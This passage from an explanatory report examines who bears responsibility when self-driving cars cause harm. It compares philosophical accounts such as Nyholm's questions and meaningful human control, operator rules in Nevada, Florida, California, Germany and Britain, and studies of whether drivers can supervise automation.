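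Like Nyholm, Köhler holds people responsible for knowingly using a dangerous and unpredictable machine. If a machine is reliable but carries a small remaining risk, people who knowingly use it may still be responsible, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the harm was. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident, for which it is right to hold no one responsible. He does not count this as a responsibility gap, just as harm from a lightning strike would not be one.

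Köhler's objection removes the basis for Nyholm's argument but does not invalidate the five questions. In a footnote, he quotes all five and remarks that they are exactly the questions anyone would ask after an accident with an instrument.

Investigators who accepted his view would still do some things differently. They would ask what duty each person had and whether that person met it, without needing to decide whose junior partner the car was. A maker and a driver could therefore both be at fault even if they had never cooperated. This largely answers de Jong's objection that the driver and the programmers are not a team, since trainers and handlers don't have to be a team either. Driving style would matter only insofar as the chosen style was careless.

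Köhler leaves the content of the duties to further research, which is the weak point. The dog analogy won't settle what they are, because a company can update a car overnight while its owner sleeps, and no trainer can retrain a dog that way. Dog handling has no obvious counterpart to the questions of how much a driver must relearn about the car after each update and how much of that burden falls on the company.

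### Four parties and five questions

The difficulty of combining Nyholm's answers is easier to see with numbers. What follows is an illustration with made-up scores. A town has a driverless shuttle, which one evening fails to recognise a cyclist and hits her. Four parties are involved:

- An attendant from a staffing agency was aboard, with a stop button and an hour's training.
- A monitor at a security firm was watching the shuttle's cameras, and could phone the attendant but not stop the shuttle.
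- A transit company starts the shuttle every morning, sets its top speed and reads a monthly report on how it performs.
- A developer wrote the software, decides most of how the shuttle drives, studies the logs and installs updates at night.

A score of 2 means that the description largely fits the party, 1 that it partly fits and 0 that it doesn't fit.

| Party | Supervises and controls | Can start, take over or stop | Sets driving style | Well placed to monitor | Understands the system | Total |
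|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Transit company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

With equal weights, the developer scores highest, with 6. But the power to stop the shuttle might seem more important than the rest, since it could have saved the cyclist. If it counts three times, the attendant scores 1 + (3 × 2) + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, the transit company 7, the developer 6 and the monitor 4. If it counts twice, the attendant, the transit company and the developer tie at 6.

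Adding scores may be the wrong method. On the traditional view, blame requires both control and knowledge, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a party qualifies only if it has a 2 under supervision or stopping (forms of control) and a 2 under monitoring or understanding (forms of knowledge). Then nobody qualifies, because the attendant meets only the control requirement, and the monitor and the developer meet only the knowledge requirement. Under a softer rule that requires at least a 1 in all four columns, only the transit company qualifies.

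| Rule | Who is most responsible |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Developer |
| Power to stop counts three times | Attendant |
| Full control and full knowledge both necessary | Nobody |
| Some of every kind of control and knowledge necessary | Transit company |

Other scores would produce more agreement. But Nyholm's list gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over the others, and the choice between them can decide the case.

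If the attendant and the monitor instead work directly for the transit company, and their powers and knowledge count as the company's own, the company takes the highest of the three scores in each column: 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. Its total is 7, or 11 if stopping counts three times, and it also passes both of the stricter rules. The company is now the answer every time, though only the employment contracts have changed. This supports de Jong's suspicion that the trouble comes from people belonging to separate organisations. It is also a reason not to treat contractors as separate from the company that hired them, because that would let a company shed responsibility by outsourcing. Pooling the scores has a drawback, though, since a company can employ one person who sees the danger and another who has the button without giving them a quick way to talk.

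The table also leaves out conduct. If the developer had warned the transit company never to run the shuttle after sunset, and the company ran it anyway, most people would blame the company whatever the totals. If the attendant was asleep, that matters more than whether the job scores a 1 or a 2. Köhler's duties cover such facts, while the five questions mainly identify whose conduct to examine.

### Meaningful human control

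A rival approach starts from how people should arrange a system before anything goes wrong. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and several governments demanded that humans keep such control over the use of force but had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) and suggested applying it to self-driving cars as well. They set two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

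Tracking means that the system responds reliably to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to work well, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A car could have the same defect if it stopped for every pedestrian in its tests because all of them happened to be on marked crossings.

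A car with no driver can still be under meaningful human control, because the relevant humans can include designers, lawmakers and society at large. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can meet their conditions for such control and still serve bad ends.

Tracing builds on the familiar idea that a driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes is still responsible, because he decided to drink before driving. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as a person who secretly tampered with the brakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to groups of people and machines. A pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will allow her to do what she ought to do. If she neglects to check, she may be responsible for being helpless later. But she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and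 if they let her down, the responsibility may be theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) sets the condition that at least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The same person or group must meet both requirements. The paper applies this condition to "dual-mode" cars, which a human can drive or hand over to the automation.

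Such a car fails when its maker knows the limits of the system and of human attention but passes all responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The drivers accept this responsibility but badly overestimate the car or their own ability to take over.

Nyholm's questions would only identify both the driver and the maker as loci of responsibility. Under the tracing condition, the split between them is a defect that someone should fix before the car is on the road. The driver might learn enough about the system to supervise it properly, or the maker might accept responsibility for what only the maker understands.

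Tracing also combines understanding with control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) defines understanding to include practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge, and requires the person to be physically and mentally able to do their job. A driver who has memorised the manual but can't react in time does not qualify. The shuttle's attendant wouldn't qualify either, because they lack the knowledge. The developer's engineers might, if they accepted responsibility for how the shuttle behaves around cyclists, even though none of them could have stopped it that evening. Tracing can therefore count the control a designer exercised months earlier over how the machine would behave.

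Counting a group as an agent brings back the problem of many hands, discussed earlier in this section, within a single firm. In a large company, one department may know about the flaw while another signs the papers that accept responsibility. If the company counts as a single agent, it formally meets the condition, though no human in it does.

### What a driver wants from the car

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also try to make tracking precise enough for engineers to use. They arrange reasons on a scale by how closely each is connected to what the car does. Wanting to steer right is close to the action, wanting to get home safely is further away, and a society's traffic norms and values are further still. The more distant reasons usually explain the closer ones. For example, a person steers right to take the road home.

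They use the scale to analyse the fatal Tesla crash in Florida. The car responded well to the driver's immediate intentions. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But he also had two more general intentions, to leave the driving to the car and to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to detect when these conflicted. It failed to detect the truck. It also failed to detect that the driver was in no state to step in, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road as a precaution.

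The tracking test goes beyond Nyholm's question about who is able to stop the car. The driver in Florida was able to stop it, so by Nyholm's test he was in control until the end. By the tracking test he was not, because a car that only obeys the pedals does not respond to everything that matters to its driver. But nearly every driver wants to arrive safely, so nearly every crash that better engineering could have prevented might count as a failure of tracking. The test is therefore useful for finding improvements, but it is poor at distinguishing a blameworthy design from an ordinary imperfect one.

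Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, applied both conditions to three crashes, including the one in Florida. They found that tracking had failed each time, because people want cars to brake or swerve before hitting something and these cars did not do so adequately. On tracing, they thought it highly doubtful that the drivers could appreciate what the system could do or how slowly they themselves would react. They name the driver and the system's designer as those who could have meaningful control at Levels 1 to 3 of automation, and only the designer at Levels 4 and 5, though they add that society's reasons matter at every level. They don't list remote monitors or fleet operators.

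### Scoring the tracing condition

Calvert and colleagues also devised a rating scheme for tracing, which they call an evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how it works. The assessor considers four aspects in order:

- A: how far anyone exerts operational control over the vehicle
- B: how far a human is involved
- C: how well a human can understand and use the system
- D: how well a human can understand their moral responsibility for it

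Each person who might be in control gets a score for each aspect on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top mark. The assessor keeps only the highest score for each aspect, on the grounds that one fully capable person is enough. The assessor then works down the list, carrying forward the lower of the new score and the result from the step before. The result at D is the final rating, which is therefore the smallest of the four highest scores.

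In their example, a dual-mode car scores 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for moral responsibility. Each step carries forward the lowest score so far, so the car gets 2 out of 5. An average would have been 3.25, hiding the two low scores. Taking the minimum suits the idea that each part of tracing is necessary, and it avoids the trade-offs that caused trouble with the shuttle.

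But the scheme, as they describe it, can miss the failure that the tracing condition is meant to catch. The assessor picks the highest score separately for each aspect, so the scores can come from different people. Suppose the maker understands a car perfectly but accepts hardly any responsibility for it, scoring 5 on C and 1 on D, while the driver accepts full responsibility but barely understands the car, scoring 1 on C and 5 on D. If A and B are both 5, the car gets a 5 overall, even though no one scores more than 1 on both understanding and responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warned about this case.

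Changing the order of the steps fixes this. The assessor should first find each person's lower score on C and D, which is 1 for both the maker and the driver, and then take the highest of these. The car's rating falls to 1. The scheme would then test whether one human has both of the things that C and D measure, as the tracing condition does.

Even a repaired score would not show who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues state that their theory does not cover how much control makes someone a suitable target of moral responsibility, or how much responsibility that person has. They want to reduce several kinds of responsibility gap, only one of which concerns blame. Another arises when people cannot carry out their duties towards a system, and a third when they cannot explain to others what it did. A low rating is a reason to redesign the car or retrain the driver, but it does not settle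 De Jong's question about how to divide responsibility after a crash.

### Whose reasons, and how much control

Tracking also raises the question of which reasons the car should respond to. Calvert and colleagues count as a reason anything that can motivate and explain what a person does, and give the example of a driver in a hurry to get home who decides to ignore a stop sign. They hope that an automated car would stop anyway. But the car would then be following better reasons than the driver's actual ones, and someone has to say which reasons are better.

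*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* develops this objection. It argues that the system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an action, and that a design which tracks the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. But if tracking helps to determine who is responsible, the relevant reasons must belong to particular people, like a parent's special reason to protect her own child. Many consequentialists deny that such reasons exist. They think everyone has the same reasons, for instance to bring about as few deaths as possible, so they could not accept the framework as it stands. A car company may not want to take sides, but it can't build a car that tracks reasons without some view of whose reasons count.

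Recent work from Delft, where much of this theory originated, treats meaningful human control as a matter of degree that researchers can measure. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested it with 24 drivers in a simulator. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, their paper on the study, contrasts automated systems with simple tools, for which the user alone can be responsible. This contrast does not quite answer Köhler, who holds makers responsible along with users. Suryana's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If so, regulators who adopt the idea will have to choose how much control is enough.

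## How statutes pick out the responsible party

Unlike Nyholm, lawmakers have to say who is responsible, because a police officer who sees a car run a red light must know whom to ticket. Under early American rules, the responsible party was whoever switched the automation on. Under a 2018 British law, responsibility depends on whether a human has to monitor the car. Newer laws in Britain, Germany and California assign duties to named roles they create or to the manufacturer.

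A statute shows whom a legislature chose to hold responsible, which may not be the person who deserves blame. Lawmakers also want someone the police can find, who carries insurance and who has a reason to make the car safer. Many of these laws use the phrase "shall be deemed", which treats something as true for a legal purpose whether or not it is, so the law can count someone as the driver even if that person was asleep at home.

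### Whoever switched the system on

Nevada had detailed rules in force by March 1, 2012. Under the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), a person became the operator of a self-driving car "when the person causes the autonomous vehicle to engage", that is, when they switched the automation on, even if they were not in the car. The operator counted as the driver for the purpose of enforcing traffic law. Anyone who wanted to use such a car needed a $5 endorsement on their driving licence and had to acknowledge on the application that the traffic laws applied to them at all times.

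Florida's legislature adopted nearly the same rule in 2012. The version in Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) makes a person the operator when they cause the car's "autonomous technology to engage", again whether or not they are aboard.

Lawmakers understandably liked this test, because activation happens at a definite moment, one person usually does it, and the car can log it. The test also has some moral basis, since activation is a form of control. But it works badly when a long time passes between the activation and the violation. If a depot worker activates a robotaxi at six in the morning and it runs a red light across town that evening, the worker is still its driver on a literal reading of Nevada's rule.

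For cars still under test, Nevada's regulators required the operator to understand and supervise the car as well as switch it on. Two people had to ride in each test car. Both had to be trained in what the car could and could not do, and both had to watch for malfunctions. One of them, the operator, had to sit where they could take over the steering, throttle and brakes.

California also began regulating self-driving cars in 2012. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA under the title *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), defines the operator as the person "seated in the driver's seat" or, if that seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A person in the driver's seat is therefore the operator even if someone else started the system. The rule seems to be based on that person being in a position to take over.

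That fallback doesn't make a robotaxi customer the operator, even though the customer's tap on a phone could be said to cause the system to engage. Under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of regulations from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, someone who calls a car and enters an address is only a passenger, with no part in switching the system on, watching over it or driving it. Someone else, presumably at the company, must have switched it on, but the definition of an operator doesn't specify which employee.

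None of these rules covers driver assistance. Nevada excluded features such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and California's definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3. A person using a Level 2 system is subject to the same law as any other driver.

### A German driver who may look away

Germany's legislature also chose activation as the test for Level 3 cars. Under section 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), anyone who "aktiviert" (activates) such a system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even though they are not steering by hand. But section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls.

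Even with this permission, the driver must stay alert enough to resume driving without delay when the system issues a takeover request. They must also resume if they notice that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, or if obvious circumstances ought to make them notice. A driver reading a message does not have to notice a faded lane marking, but would have little excuse for missing a hailstorm.

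Under the German Act, therefore, a person can be the driver without having to watch the road. This makes activation a fairer test of responsibility than it was in Nevada in 2012, because whoever activates the system takes on duties that a distracted human can plausibly meet. Whether people can in fact resume driving in the time they get is an empirical question, which legislation cannot settle.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that if the car hurts somebody, liability falls first on its keeper, even if the keeper was not at fault. The keeper is usually the person who runs the car and has it in their name. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect or a mistake by the automation. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault,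 but the driver can rebut this by proving that they took proper care. The victim can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for the other parties to settle who is responsible.

Those arguments depend on a few seconds of data. German law requires the car to record where it was, when the system was driving and when the system asked the driver to take over. Without that record, a driver could claim that no request came while the manufacturer claimed that the driver ignored one.

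A driver cannot gain the right to look away by tampering with a less automated system. In *Beschluss v. 21.10.2024* (2024), the Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) held that a car's level of automation is a general classification, which does not rise when someone modifies the car in ways its maker never intended.

Few people currently use these rules. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems in production cars, but in early 2026 they announced that they would drop them, reportedly because the systems cost too much and few customers wanted them. The legislature has meanwhile revised the Act, and the upper house approved the amendment on May 8, 2026 (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The government's draft replaced the term "highly or fully automated" with "automated" to bring German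 terminology closer to international usage.

### Florida makes the system the operator

The rule that whoever switches on a self-driving car is its driver became more awkward as companies prepared to run cars with nobody in them. Nevada kept the rule but narrowed it. According to Public.Law's *“Driver” defined*, the person who engages the system is generally still the driver, but in a fully autonomous car, a "natural person" (a human being, not a company) is the driver only if they own the car. So a depot worker who switches on a company's car is not its driver, but a man who sends his own driverless car to collect a parcel is. A fleet company is not a natural person, so it may still count as the driver when it engages its cars, but the wording leaves some doubt.

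In 2019, Florida's legislature stopped using activation to identify the operator. Under the current text, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator", even if a person is in the car. An owner who sits behind the wheel and switches on a Level 3 system is therefore not the operator in Florida, but would be in California.

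The new rule describes a driverless ride better than the old one did, because the system is doing the driving. But software cannot pay a fine, appear in court or lose a licence. Under the Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2025), Florida's licensing rules don't apply to a fully autonomous car that runs without a human operator. In practice, the new rule removes the person who pressed the button from the operator's role without giving that role to another human.

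The definition also applies only "for purposes of this chapter", which covers traffic rules, so it does not decide who pays an injured pedestrian. Legal Reader, a legal news site, lists a defective sensor, flawed software, inadequate testing, poor maintenance and failure to respond to a malfunction as possible causes of a crash, and a different company could be responsible for each. The pedestrian would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law to establish which one. As of June 2026, there was no reported Florida decision on injuries from a fully autonomous vehicle, according to a law firm's memo, *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026).

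Legal Reader reports that fully autonomous cars in Florida must carry $1 million of primary liability insurance, along with other cover. Claimants must still show that someone insured is liable, but those who do will not go unpaid just because the defendant is broke.

Florida has in effect named a machine as the responsible party, although Sparrow rejected the machine as a candidate for punishment. People wrote, tested and maintained the system, and the legislature has left it to the courts to find any who were at fault. Some of them may well have been, so this is not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense.

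Florida's change of mind is also good evidence that these rules reflect policy rather than what people deserve. Pressing the button gave a person the same control over the car, and the same knowledge of what it would do, in 2012 and in 2020, but it made them the operator only in 2012. The same section says that lawmakers want uniform rules across the state, and it bars local governments from imposing their own taxes or requirements on self-driving cars. The legislature seems to have cared more about making driverless services practical than about what the person at the button deserved.

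### London's robotaxis and the need to monitor

Parliament designed Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 around the victim. Section 2 makes a car's insurer pay for an accident that the car causes while driving itself, and nobody has to prove negligence. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by a London law firm, sets out four conditions:

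1. The automated vehicle caused the accident while it was driving itself.
2. The accident happened on a road or in a public place in Great Britain.
3. The vehicle had insurance at the time.
4. Somebody suffered damage as a result.

An insured person can claim for damage she suffers herself, as when an owner is injured by her own car. A victim who was partly to blame can expect less money.

Under this Act, a car is driving itself only in a mode in which no individual is controlling it and no individual needs to monitor it. Whether monitoring is needed depends on the mode, regardless of what people actually do. A driverless car therefore still counts as driving itself when a passenger chooses to watch the road, while a car that needs a safety driver to watch the road does not count even if that driver is watching a film.

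On September 3, 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars that run software from the British company Wayve. A licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. If the safety driver has to supervise the car, the car needs monitoring, so the insurer's automatic liability does not seem to apply. Anthony Gold's article takes this view, but adds that having a person in the driver's seat isn't decisive on its own and that the answer would depend on the car's mode and the safety driver's duties.

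Suppose one of these cars turns across a cyclist and breaks her leg. If the 2018 Act applied, the insurer would pay once she showed that the car caused the accident while driving itself. If it does not, she can argue that the safety driver missed a reasonable opportunity to stop the car, and ordinary motor insurance would then normally cover the claim. But the safety driver may reply that the car turned without warning. The cyclist would then have to show that the braking system or the software was defective, or that a company was otherwise negligent. To prove this, she would probably need sensor recordings and software logs that belong to the companies she is suing.

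The cyclist's claim is hardest to prove in the situation that worried Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, where a human has the duty to intervene but no realistic chance of doing so. The company put the safety driver there to make the ride safer, but the driver's presence may leave the cyclist with a weaker claim than she would have against a car with nobody at the wheel.

The monitoring test was a reasonable choice by Parliament in 2018, because it fills what was then the obvious gap, a crash with no human driver to sue. But the test has only two possible answers, so it handles a supervised robotaxi badly, since a human is nominally the driver while a computer does nearly all the driving.

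### Britain's roles for users and companies

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a set of roles to the British scheme. It became law in May 2024, but the government is bringing it into force in stages and plans to have all the regulations in place in late 2027. In June 2026 it published a draft of the safety principles that will guide approval of the cars. Self-driving cars would have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which Anthony Gold's article describes as notably more than the law expects of ordinary motorists.

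The company that puts a car forward for approval, which could be the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must make sure the car keeps meeting the legal test for safe self-driving for as long as the car has approval, and regulators can fine the company or order it to fix problems. This is close to the duty Köhler gives a dog's trainer, except that it continues after the sale. It also settles part of what he left open, since the company that can change the software overnight is still responsible for it after the change.

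The "user-in-charge" is a person who sits where they could drive while an approved system drives. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company and its regulator deal with it. But the immunity is narrow, and the user-in-charge still has other driver's duties unrelated to steering or braking, such as having insurance.

The immunity also depends on the user being ready to take over. After a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the Act), the user has a period to resume driving. Once that period ends, the user can be held responsible for the driving as any driver would be, regardless of who switched the system on.

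For journeys on which nobody aboard has to be ready to drive, the Act requires a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The same company can be both the licensed operator and the authorised self-driving entity. If two companies hold the roles, each has its own duties, which should reduce the confusion over responsibilities that worried de Jong. Some confusion will remain, because a car stalled on a level crossing might be the result of a software fault, a slow response by the operator, or both.

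### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany allows Level 4 cars only in areas that the authorities have approved, and each car needs a "Technische Aufsicht", or technical supervisor. The Road Traffic Act defines this supervisor as a human being who can deactivate the car while it is running and approve manoeuvres for it. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) compares the arrangement to a remote control with a kill switch.

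The title "technical supervisor" is a little misleading. The Act requires a Level 4 car to be able to drive without the supervisor constantly watching it, so the job is closer to remote assistance with the power to stop the car.

Say that a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the only way around it is across a solid white line. The procedure under the Act is roughly as follows:

1. The car stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.
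2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic, the supervisor must approve it.
4. The car then carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

The supervisor can sometimes specify a manoeuvre instead, but the car has to check it and refuse if it would endanger people. The supervisor and the car can each block a manoeuvre. The supervisor must also switch the system off at once when the car signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the car's condition, and contact the passengers if the car has stopped itself for safety.

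These rules would have helped to sort out the school bus case in Austin, in which a remote agent wrongly answered that there was no bus with active signals. A German technical supervisor with a poor picture on the screen would have had no duty to approve anything and a good reason to refuse. A supervisor who approved a manoeuvre anyway would have broken a rule that is easy to state. In Texas it was much less clear what duties the agent had to anyone except an employer.

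The Act also gives duties to the keeper and the manufacturer. The keeper must maintain the car's systems, make sure that somebody does the technical supervisor's job, and store data on when the system was on, which manoeuvres someone approved and what commands came from outside. A person with a legal claim after a crash can ask to see the data. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car from hackers, write a manual, declare that the car meets the technical requirements, and offer training in how the car works.

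The rules on liability limit the risk that the technical supervisor, a human at a screen whose first and last names regulators may collect, becomes a scapegoat. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the law presumes that a driver was at fault but does not presume this of the supervisor, so a victim has to show that the supervisor was at least negligent. The keeper remains liable regardless of fault. The Library of Congress (2021) adds that keepers must take out extra liability insurance for the technical supervisor.

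Even this fairly complete list of duties does not settle who ultimately pays. The research service considers dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the biggest remaining challenge in bringing these cars to market. A victim can get paid while the insurer and manufacturer are still disputing who is responsible.

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge also call the law a kind of proof of concept and expect that it will need major changes before private owners can use it. It suits companies and public transport operators, which can afford to staff a control room, but a family that owns one Level 4 car is unlikely to employ a technical supervisor.

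### California sends the notice to the manufacturer

Until recently, driverless cars in California could break traffic rules without getting a ticket (Miami Herald, 2026, carrying a Los Angeles Times report). Under Assembly Bill 1777, which the state enacted in 2024, a police officer who sees an apparent violation while the system is driving has been able, since July 1, 2026, to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance".

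Under this law, if another company installs the driving system after the car is built, the installer counts as the manufacturer. For a Jaguar that Waymo has converted into a robotaxi, the notice should therefore go to Waymo. The company that supplied the driving system is probably also the one best placed to fix the fault.

Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer may tell the car's remote staff that a notice of noncompliance is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers or hand it to an employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV. The deadline can be 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed the driving was dangerous.

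A notice is much weaker than a ticket. It carries no fine of its own, does not "create a presumption that the autonomous vehicle is unsafe", and leaves the company free to dispute what happened. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that critics complained the bill does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The department can now take away or restrict a company's permit for failing to report. But a company that reports every red light its cars run has complied with the reporting rule, though the department may still act on the violations themselves.

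The better argument for the notices is that they collect information. A fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a company with a large fleet, but 40 notices about the same kind of junction could persuade the department to restrict its permit. Unlike a human driver's lapse, a violation by one self-driving car may reflect how thousands of them behave. The notices also make it hard for the manufacturer to claim the next time that it didn't know about the problem.

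The same bill requires manufacturers to track the status of all their driverless cars on public roads and to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The "remote human operator" who answers must be able to immobilise the car or arrange for it to move. If emergency services tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. These duties ensure that manufacturers in California meet Nyholm's condition of being well placed to monitor a car.

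In these laws, understanding is mainly a qualification for a role. Nevada's test crews needed instruction in their cars' limits, and German manufacturers must offer training to the people who run their cars. This resembles the tracing condition, which calls for at least one human who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. None of the laws uses driving style to identify the responsible party, so an owner does not become the driver by picking an aggressive setting, though a court might still consider the choice careless.

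### Proposals in China, Russia and South Korea

A draft Chinese traffic law would shift liability for violations and crashes from the driver to the carmaker while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). The proposal, still a draft in late August 2026, would not help people who use Level 2 assistance, whom a Chinese guiding case treats as drivers.

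German law and the Chinese draft both address a system that drives while a human waits in reserve. German law treats that human as the driver but provides a defence, whereas the Chinese draft holds the company directly responsible. Neither choice follows from the facts about what each party can see or stop.

A rule that depends on whether the system is active also has to cover the seconds around a handover. If the carmaker's liability ends when the system switches off, the carmaker has a reason to make the system return control early, perhaps just before a crash the system can no longer avoid. Britain's 2024 Act reduces this problem by giving the user time to respond. A fair response time depends on how quickly people can work out what is happening on the road.

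In November 2026 the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, was still considering a government bill on driverless vehicles. PenzaInform, a regional news site, reports that the owner, the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system could be held responsible for a crash. The decision would take account of the mode the vehicle was in, whether the system was working properly, and whether people had followed the operating rules. Owners would need liability insurance, and a remote operator would help in unusual situations. The bill seems to leave the responsible party undecided until after an investigation, which is fairer in principle than naming one party in advance but slower for the victim.

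Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, made a proposal close to Köhler's at a seminar in South Korea's National Assembly in August 2026. He argued that investigators should stop asking who drove and find out who held which role, authority and duty, and whether they fulfilled it. Seol (2026), in *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*, reports that Kim wanted one comprehensive law because the current rules are scattered across several statutes and leave those duties unclear. His proposal has the same weakness as Köhler's, since somebody still has to specify the duties.

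### One red light under four laws

Suppose a woman owns a car with a Level 3 system that works on city streets. She sits in the driver's seat, switches the system on and reads her email. The car drives through a red light without issuing a takeover request. Nobody is hurt, but a police officer sees it.

The table shows who would probably answer for the violation under four of these laws. It also covers two variations, one where she ignored a timely takeover request from the car and one where the car is a robotaxi with only a passenger aboard. The British column assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the car is approved under it.

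| | Nevada's 2012 regulation | German Road Traffic Act | Britain's 2024 Act | California since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reading, no takeover request | Owner | Owner is the driver but probably has a defence | The authorised self-driving entity | Owner is the operator, but the notice can go to the manufacturer |
| Owner ignored a takeover request | Owner | Owner | Owner, once the time to respond has run out | The same as above |
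| Robotaxi with a passenger | Whoever engaged the system | No driver; the technical supervisor only for a breach of duty | The authorised self-driving entity, and the licensed operator if it failed in its own duties | The manufacturer |

Nevada's old rule gives the simplest and harshest results. It holds the owner responsible in the first two rows, although she received a warning, and ignored it, in only one of them. A fine under such a rule might still be defensible as a price for using the car, but it would not show that she had done something wrong.

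German and British law distinguish the two cases differently. In Germany, the owner is the driver throughout, and the cases differ in whether she broke her duty to resume driving. In Britain, she starts with immunity and can lose it. This difference matters if the evidence is poor, because a person with immunity does not have to explain why she was reading.

California's law is the least clear. The person in the driver's seat is the operator, but the bill does not limit notices to manufacturers to cases where nobody is in the car. An officer could apparently send the manufacturer a notice even with someone in the driver's seat, and it is unclear whether that person could also get a ticket.

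Three of the laws do not hold the robotaxi passenger responsible. Under Nevada's 2012 wording, a prosecutor might have argued that the passenger's tap caused the car to engage. Almost nobody would think the passenger deserved a ticket for that, which may be why California's regulators defined what a passenger does.

If the car had also hit a pedestrian in the crossing, compensation under German law would work the same way in every row. The pedestrian could claim from the keeper's insurer straight away, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the driver, the technical supervisor or the manufacturer.

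## Experiments on whether people can supervise and understand automated cars

The German and British rules for Level 3 cars assume that someone who is reading email can be driving again soon after a request. With driver assistance, the driver instead has to keep watching for hours and notice, without any request, that the car is about to go wrong. Psychologists and engineers have tested whether people can do either job. Most people manage in most trials, but enough fail to raise doubts about whether drivers should be blamed for failing.

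### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a job because people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less reason that person has to watch it and the less practice they get at doing the job.

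A driver who sees the automation steer correctly for an hour learns that checking it is rarely useful, and checks less. The driver's mind also wanders because so little happens. When something goes wrong, the driver has to work out where the other vehicles are and what the automation is doing. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that a sudden failure may not leave enough time to regain this awareness.

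The pattern also appears outside cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies, some from aviation and process control, in which more automation improved routine work but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. Trust seems to be part of the explanation. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

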